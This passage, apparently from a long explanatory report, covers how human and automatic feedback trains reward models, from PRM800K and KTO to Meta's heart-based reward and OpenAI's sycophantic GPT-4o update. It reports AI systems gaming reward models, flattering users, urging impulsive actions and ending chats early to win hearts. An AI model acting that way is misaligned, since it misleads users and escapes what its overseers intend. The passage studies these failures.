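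After version 12, the team used predictions of whether users would reply or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores for ranking answers in rejection sampling. This limits how much the policy can exploit those scores, because it is trained to imitate a fixed set of selected answers and is not continually updated to raise the scores.

### Engagement and benefit

These results do not show that the characters were good for the people who talked to them. Breadth and depth go up when someone enjoys a story with a character, but also when someone lonely stays up all night chatting. Labellers did not correct for the difference, because their main task was to choose the more engaging answer. Nie and colleagues list well-being among the product's purposes but did not measure it, and even if they had, a week-long test would miss harms that develop slowly.

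They did track some qualities that users would probably value. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of answers in which a character broke its instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Other abilities declined. Version 14, the release with the largest gain in breadth, scored 55.8% on a test of basic programming, compared with 86.0% for Llama 3.1 70B.

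## Marking each step of a mathematical solution

Meta's labellers judged which answers were engaging, and people often disagree about that. Most steps in a mathematical solution are either right or wrong, so developers can ask labellers to find the exact step where a solution goes wrong. OpenAI did this, with Scale AI's help, to create PRM800K, a public dataset of 800,000 marks on single steps. A language model wrote the solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems.

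*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used the dataset to test whether marking each step trains a better reward model than checking the final answer. The paper called a model trained on step marks a process reward model. An outcome reward model learns only whether the whole solution is right.

### One labelled solution

One problem in the dataset asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model's solution has 16 steps. The first two state the goal and suggest factoring both numbers into primes. The labeller marked both as neutral (0) because they are not wrong but make no progress. In the third step, the model wrote that 200,000 is 2^9 × 5^4, but that product is 320,000. The labeller marked this step negative (−1), along with one of four alternative steps, which contained the same mistake, and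 stopped there. The task took a little over four and a half minutes.

The other 13 steps have no marks. Most are correct, including the factoring of 20!, but the wrong factors of 200,000 lead to an answer of 320,000 instead of 40,000. Near the end, the model wrote that the lowest shared powers are 9 and 4. That follows from the earlier steps but is false, so it is unclear how a labeller should mark it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) looks only for the first error because of this ambiguity. Lightman and colleagues instead stopped at the first error because finding it takes a labeller about as much work as judging the whole solution without an answer key, and because the rule simplified the comparison with outcome reward models.

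Labellers were supposed to give a step a positive mark (+1) only if it was correct, fit what came before, was something a smart person might reasonably try, and could be checked in about 30 seconds. They were supposed to mark even a true step negative if checking it took pencil and paper. A sensible idea that later failed could still get a positive mark, because the researchers wanted models to learn to recover from dead ends.

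### Choosing labellers and solutions

Every labeller first marked the same 30 questions as a screening test. In later batches, the researchers included some solutions they had already marked, so they could keep checking each labeller's marks against their own.

In the first phase of the project, labellers often marked several possible next steps and could write their own if all were wrong. In the second phase, they marked complete solutions, which the researchers selected using their best process reward model so far. The researchers favoured convincing wrong solutions, which the reward model scored highly despite a wrong final answer. The reward model must have underrated an error in each of these solutions, so labelling them is likely to teach it something. Obviously bad solutions also take time to label, but the reward model already gives them low scores.

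In a simulation, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. But when the researchers repeatedly retrained the selecting model in the simulation, the process became unstable and the results did not improve.

### From step marks to one score

A process reward model reads a solution and, at the end of each step, predicts how a labeller would mark it. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as other marks. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct. Suppose a solution has three steps, which the model judges 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 likely to be correct:

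0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.34

The score is low mostly because of the doubtful third step. Multiplying also penalises long solutions. Twenty steps that are each 95% likely to be correct multiply to 0.36, about the same as the three-step solution, although none of them looks doubtful. A simpler rule takes the lowest step score, which is 0.4 for the three-step solution.

### Step marks against final answers

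The researchers tested the reward models on 500 MATH problems kept out of training. A language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The baseline was majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. A second test used questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question.

| Test | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
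|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| 234 recent exam questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, so dataset size cannot explain the process model's lead. But the two datasets contained different solutions, and only PRM800K was weighted towards convincing mistakes. Checking final answers also labels a solution as good even if it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

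To separate these effects, the researchers needed many more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used their large process reward model in place of human labellers. A small language model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem, and the researchers labelled every solution in three ways: with the large model's scores for the steps, with its single score for the whole solution, and with a check of the final answer. They then trained small reward models on each kind of label.

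Step marks gave the best results at every dataset size. The large model's verdicts gave better results than final-answer checks, probably because the model could reject some solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

The gap between training on step marks and training on verdicts is good evidence that detail in the labels matters, because the same judge labelled the same solutions. A 16-step solution receives more marks than verdicts, but the extra marks add information only if the solution is wrong, by showing where the mistake is. An outcome reward model has to infer that position by comparing many solutions, which is difficult on hard problems because most solutions contain an error somewhere.

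The number of labels still matters. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that training on step marks and training on final answers led to similar error rates on easier problems, though step marks needed less data. Lightman and colleagues think their own results differed because of the amount of data, since in their simulation a small set of step marks did about as well as a large set of outcome labels.

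The stand-in for human labellers made mistakes, and a small model may find its labels easier to learn than human ones. But the researchers graded the results against the true answers, so copying those mistakes did not count as success. A bigger limitation is that these experiments tested how well a reward model selects finished solutions, and did not use it to train a policy.

### When a model marks the steps

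Most later work has tried to avoid the cost of human step marks. In a common method, a model continues a partial solution several times, and the label for the latest step is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes *Math-Shepherd*, which uses this method.

This measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. In the factoring example, a model might correct the false factorization 200,000 = 2^9 × 5^4 and reach 40,000, and the wrong step would then get a good label. On a hard problem, a correct step can get a bad label because every continuation goes wrong later.

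*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with human marks from PRM800K. The two matched only 61% to 67% of the time, and using larger models had no clear benefit. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71% when another model removed continuations that had succeeded by correcting the step. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the human marks, since PRM800K's labellers could mark a correct step negative for being hard to check.

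In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team measured how these errors affect a reward model. They trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. A model gets a high F1 score only if it does well on both flawed and correct solutions. The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of eight solutions, and counted how often the chosen solution's final answer was right.

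| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Continuations and judge, where they agree | 1.5 million | 73.5 | 67.6% |

Models trained on human marks found errors better than models trained on either of the other two single sources, with less than a third as many examples. Their advantage was largest on the hardest problems, even though the human-marked dataset, PRM800K, covers only MATH. On easy school problems, models trained on labels from continuations did better.

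The order reversed when the models picked among eight solutions, and none of the three beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. This test gives full credit for a right answer even if the steps are faulty. In such solutions, the model trained on human marks found the error 38% of the time on average, compared with 4% for one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels. A developer who looked only at final answers could therefore prefer the worse step labels.

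The last row of the table shows that automatic labels can produce a far better model than the human marks in PRM800K. The researchers kept only solutions on which the continuations and the judge agreed about where the first error was, which removed about half of their three million examples. The remaining set was still nearly six times as large as PRM800K, so the result does not show that a filtered automatic label is more useful than a human one.

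Using labels from continuations also changes how step scores should be combined. If a model has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer after each of three steps, multiplying the three scores gives 12.5%, although the model's chance of success is still 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked better for scoring models trained on these labels.

The advantage of step labels may not extend far beyond mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the advantage on mathematical problems, using PRM800K's human labels. Across 14 subjects, including law and medicine, a language model supplied the step labels, and ordinary process and outcome reward models did about equally well. Outcome models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict did best. Lee and colleagues attribute the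 loss of the advantage to errors in the automatic labels and the length of the solutions. Newer models often make a mistake and then correct it, but a process reward model that stops at the first error gives no credit for the correction.

Deng, Liu and colleagues still called reliable step labels "a central bottleneck" in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (October 2026). They calculated step scores from a model's internal activity instead, and did about 1.5 percentage points better on average than the strongest other automatic method they tested. Researchers still use PRM800K as a point of comparison, for example in *SPRM* (November 2026).

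### Replacing the reward model with a program

Many developers have removed the learned reward model from mathematical training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards from simple programs. These programs compared the final answer with a known one, ran the model's code on test cases, and checked that the reasoning was in the right place. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, without any human examples of reasoning or marks on steps.

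The researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because policies tended to find shortcuts to high scores. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that they abandoned process reward models partly because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check for correctness. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that a policy can exploit the flaws of a process reward model. Such exploitation is another case of reward overoptimisation. It does not contradict the 2023 results, which did not involve training a policy.

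When only the final answer is checked, a policy can earn the reward with faulty reasoning, as Lightman and colleagues had pointed out. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often wrote invalid proofs and accepted the flawed proofs of others. Many proof problems also have no final answer to check.

One solution is to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used the checker to reward steps as well as whole proofs. If a proof failed, every step from the first error onwards got the lower reward, much as PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first mistake. With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised one model's success rate from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a standard test, but made no difference on the harder ProofNet.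 Step rewards beat whole-proof rewards alone in most of their experiments.

Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it is useful. PRM800K's labellers made that distinction by marking correct but pointless steps neutral. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended question.

### What is left to human judgement

For proofs in ordinary language, Shao and colleagues returned to human labels. Mathematicians scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict the scores. The verifier could predict the right score but cite errors that weren't in the proof, so the experts also scored the quality of its criticisms. In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and a second model that checked its criticisms replaced the human labellers entirely. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical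 Olympiad, as confirmed by mathematicians rather than the verifier.

Writing, advice and conversation have no answer key or proof checker. For tasks without a reliable automatic reward, Guo and colleagues used human annotation to create examples for supervised training, and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. They found that training for longer on a learned preference reward could lead the language model to exploit that reward. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, chose the better answer in the 66,000 comparisons that trained the helpfulness reward model.

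Even in mathematics, a correct answer may not be enough if the reasoning is hard to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, and its reward for correct answers did not penalise this. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language. This reward made the model slightly less accurate, but they kept it because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

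## Marks from users at Meta AI and ChatGPT

Chat products usually let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some also offer a heart. Each press gives the developer, at almost no cost, a mark of whether the answer pleased the user, which no program can check. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots partly on these marks. In both cases a chatbot became more eager to please than its developers wanted, although OpenAI thinks other changes may also have contributed.

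### What a button press records

When a user presses a button to mark an answer, the product can store the mark, the answer and the conversation before it. A reward model can learn to predict these marks, as it would a paid labeller's, with the binary cross-entropy loss described earlier.

Paid labellers follow written instructions and must choose between two answers to every assigned prompt, whereas users see one answer, get no instructions and usually leave no rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, could hold a finger on an answer and pick a heart, called a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

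These few marks are not a representative sample. They cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one to close a conversation warmly. Someone who gets a correct train time and puts the phone away leaves no mark, so a missing mark does not mean that the answer was bad. But Han and colleagues had to label the unmarked answers, and they gave every answer without a heart a 0. Their reward model therefore learned how likely people were to press the heart rather than how good the answer was.

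Users also cannot reliably judge work when they cannot see the outcome. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models work on tasks by day and train each night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In one test, the users could not see whether the model had completed their task. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the user had thanked the model. In a shopping test, where users knew the outcome, a version that learned only from clear verdicts did better. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. They then slowly got worse, apparently because there were too few selected examples, although those examples remained accurate. Because the users were simulated, the 80% figure is not an estimate for real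 users.

One advantage users have over paid labellers is that they know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had to infer it from the prompt. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use its product.

### Predicting a heart

Meta's researchers chose hearts over other signals partly because hearts were linked to whether new users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of answers given a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. But people who already like a product may both press more hearts and stay longer, so these figures do not show that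 earning more hearts keeps users.

The reward model started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It took up to ten turns of conversation as input and predicted the probability of a heart. At the natural rate, a million answers would include only about 1,000 with hearts, so the researchers raised the share of answers with hearts in their million training examples to 10%.

This makes the predicted probabilities far too high for real traffic, but the error is easy to calculate. In real traffic the odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999. In the training set they are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The difference in log-odds is

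log(0.1/0.9) − log(0.001/0.999) = −2.20 + 6.91 = 4.71

If the researchers sampled at random from the answers with hearts and from those without, every prediction is too high by 4.71 in log-odds. A predicted probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, so subtracting 4.71 and converting back gives a real probability of about 0.9%. A prediction of 10% corresponds to 0.1%, the average rate of hearts.

Resampling lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of answers. This was enough for Meta, because during training the policy wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score.

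On later conversations, the reward model scored an answer with a heart above an answer without one 85% of the time. But the two answers usually came from different conversations. A model can therefore do well on this test by recognising the kind of conversation, a problem CharacterFlywheel also reported. High-scoring answers were often warm farewells. The reward model seemed poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

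They also tested how much less accurate a reward model is when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the labeller had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. This is encouraging about the loss function but weak evidence about real button presses, because each label still came from a paid labeller who had read both answers, and none of the 0s came from a user who hadn't pressed anything.

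### More hearts and more goodbyes

Before training a policy, Han and colleagues checked whether the reward model's scores could predict the results of tests on users. For each of ten earlier models, they averaged the scores on 10,000 prompts and compared that average with the change in the rate of Love reactions when Meta had tested the model on users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. None of the ten models had been trained to get Love reactions, so the result does not show that the predictions stay reliable once a policy is trained to raise the score.

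The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with the same three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and Love. The helpfulness and safety reward models were trained on paid annotators' comparisons. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The three versions differed only in the weight given to the Love reward model. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

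| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

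The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million prompts to about 1,280. The 9.7% rise has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero, so the difference between scores is more meaningful. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 predicts that labellers would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

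The marks may explain the rise in safety violations. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the Love model sometimes scored proper refusals low. Filtering out some of these examples barely helped, and the researchers relied on the safety reward, which only partly counteracted the bias.

Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. The biggest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive one also began ending conversations for no reason, with messages such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time.

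In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. There is no reason to think these labels were wrong, since people had pressed the button. But people probably pressed it because a good conversation was ending, and saying goodbye earlier does not make a conversation good. Paid comparisons between a goodbye and a useful reply to the same message would have made this easier to learn. The researchers controlled the problem by keeping the weight on Love low. They also suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they did not test this.

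### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

Meta used marks to train a reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which trains the policy directly on good and bad marks, much as DPO trains it on comparisons. The good and bad answers can come from different prompts.

KTO first measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a marked answer:

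r = log[π(answer)/π_ref(answer)]

It compares r with a reference point z, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The losses are

good mark: loss = λ_good × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

bad mark: loss = λ_bad × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

Training therefore pushes the r of a good answer above the reference point and the r of a bad answer below it. The two λs set how much good and bad marks count, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off.

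Suppose one user gives a thumbs-up to answer A about the blue sky, and another gives a thumbs-down to answer B. Let β and both λs be 1. Before training, r and z are zero and each loss is 0.50. In the earlier example, training raised the probability of A from 20% to 53% and lowered that of B from 80% to 47%. That makes r 0.97 for A and −0.53 for B, while z is 0.26. The loss falls to 0.33 for A and 0.31 for B.

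If the policy makes a good answer more likely by a blunt change that also changes the probabilities of many other answers, the reference point z rises along with r and the loss barely improves. To lower the loss, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good answer. Computing z exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly. KTO uses the reference point and the way value levels off as gains or losses grow, but not necessarily the stronger response to losses, since the two λs are equal by default. When one kind of mark is rarer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving it more weight, so that good marks count between 1 and 1.5 times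 as much as bad ones overall. With one good mark for every ten bad ones, λ_good would be between 10 and 15.

Because the loss levels off, KTO largely ignores marks that strongly contradict the policy. If a good answer has a β(r − z) of −4, its mark has about one-fourteenth of the effect it would have at zero. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. Ignoring contradictory marks protects KTO against misclicks, but it can also keep the policy from learning something correct but difficult.

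Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the methods on models of roughly 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They split each existing comparison into one good and one bad answer, so KTO had less information than DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO or better. Without that stage, KTO was clearly better on Llama models of 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on another model family, Pythia. One model scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. KTO still did better than DPO on a Llama model when the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers.

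"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" says DPO will probably do better when comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions. It recommends KTO when the labels are already marks, especially if there are many more of one kind than the other. As in Meta's test of single answers, most of the evidence comes from comparisons converted into marks. KTO also needs answers labelled as bad, and a developer who treats every unmarked answer as bad is again guessing what users' silence means.

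### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

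OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

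An invented example shows how adding one reward signal can weaken the effect of another. Suppose the primary reward model scores a candid answer 2.0 and a flattering one 1.5, while a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.2 and 0.9. The primary reward alone favours the candid answer. If the two signals count equally, the candid answer averages 1.1 and the flattering one 1.2, so training favours flattery even though the primary scores have not changed. OpenAI has not published its weights or scores, so the example shows only how such a shift can happen.

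OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published earlier that week, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may enjoy praise for a bad business plan and regret the praise a month later, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose the favourable measurements over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

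The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which answers users prefer. If flattering answers get more thumbs-up in training, they will also get more in the test, so a flattering model can look like an improvement in both. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, so their doubts were informative even though there were few of them.

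OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions when they conflict with measurements. It still considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and it did not say it would stop using them.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released that August, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In a test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. Training on a score can be expected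 to improve results on similar scores, so these figures are weaker evidence about forms of sycophancy that the scoring missed.

### Do paid comparisons reward sycophancy too?

Paid comparisons also show signs of the problem found with feedback buttons, so developers may not avoid it by relying on them instead. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used these features to predict which answer the labeller had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors, though not always the best. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful answers.

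In a harsher test, the researchers compared persuasive answers that endorsed one of 266 misconceptions with answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually convincing because the researchers had used a reward model to select them from 4,096 attempts. The test therefore shows errors that a policy might learn to exploit, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary comparisons go wrong.

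Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can amplify a small bias in labels. Suppose 62% of labellers prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the agreeing answer a score 0.5 higher. If the policy agrees 10% of the time before reinforcement learning and β is 0.1, the exact solution given earlier multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^5, or 148, so the policy then agrees 94% of the time. If a slight majority of labellers preferred the correction, the same training would make agreement rarer.

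The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

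Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, because someone who shares the mistake in a prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They did not test this. Users who press thumbs buttons are always judging answers to their own prompts.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often right. The Meta team had a language model rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user's claims, and whether the claims deserved agreement. In a check, the model's ratings matched people's about 92% of the time. The team applied the model to three public datasets.

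| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | Paid workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, and much of that preference concerned valid claims. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer varied widely between datasets. It was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, so its high figure fits the conjecture about people judging their own prompts. But Anthropic's workers also wrote their own messages,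 and their gap was small. They may have cared less about the answers than people with real problems did. The comparison is inconclusive because the datasets also differ in their instructions and in the models that wrote the answers.

If most user claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly without checking the claim, even when the agreement in the data is justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing the data with enough cases in which the user is wrong.

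They also found that giving models a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about seven percentage points across 14 models. This makes it plausible that memory contributed to GPT-4o's behaviour, as OpenAI suspected, although the experiment did not use ChatGPT's memory.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Supervised fine-tuning may also be a source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, and protected a user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after training on comparisons. Training on comparisons raised the sycophancy score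 in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the rest.

OLMo 3's largest later increase, nearly 12 points on the test of opinions, came after the comparison stage, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program that checks answers does not reward flattery, so this increase is hard to attribute to labellers.

The study is good evidence that human comparisons are not the only cause of sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the models in the study learned from fixed pairs of answers, using DPO or a similar method, rather than from a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on older preferences. If models already trained to please people wrote some of the example answers, a new model could learn sycophancy by imitating those answers.

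Together, the studies suggest that human comparisons show a modest and uneven preference for answers that agree with the user, and that strong optimisation can make a model agree habitually. Sharma and colleagues thought that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably also contributed to the sycophancy they found. Replacing users with paid labellers would therefore reduce some risks but not remove the problem.

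### GPT-5's router

Developers can also use reactions from users to train a system that chooses between models. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, ChatGPT had a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred the answers, and the measured correctness of the answers.

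If a user asks the fast model a question and then switches to the reasoning model, the router probably chose badly, so the switch works as a kind of label. The label is ambiguous, because the user may have wanted a better answer or may just have been curious. It also reflects both the quality of the answer and the time spent waiting for it. Users may also be satisfied with a quick answer that is wrong, a problem that measured correctness helps with.

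In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching most users to the reasoning model. The change applied to people on its free and cheapest paid plans, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. They got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select reasoning themselves. OpenAI said in its release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, that it wanted to maximise choice. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports another reason. The router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but fewer people used ChatGPT each day, apparently because they disliked waiting. If so, users' behaviour, which had helped to train the router, also contributed to its removal.

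Automatic switching remained available elsewhere in 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described it as a setting that people could turn on or off. OpenAI had planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one, and it has since moved in that direction for free users. A later help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna as both their default model and the model behind the "Think" option. In November 2026, OpenAI also said that Dots, its always-on agents in ChatGPT, would automatically pick a model for each task and could combine several (Sood, 2026, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*). It is unclear whether users' preferences and switches still train any of these choices.

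## The firms and professionals who supply labels

ChatGPT's users rate answers for free with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but OpenAI also pays contractors to judge some of the same conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that the contractors read real users' chats, some of which include sensitive personal information. They rate and criticise the answers and check, among other things, that ChatGPT has not been too sycophantic. InstructGPT needed about 40 contractors. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand, according to an internal document that Cox cites in a second report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026).

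Developers buy much of this labour from a few specialised firms, which recruit the workers, run the projects and deliver the data.

### Mercor and its rivals

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, using interviews conducted by AI. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data, according to *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a magazine feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that build large AI models, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi's summary of a financial document that The Information obtained.

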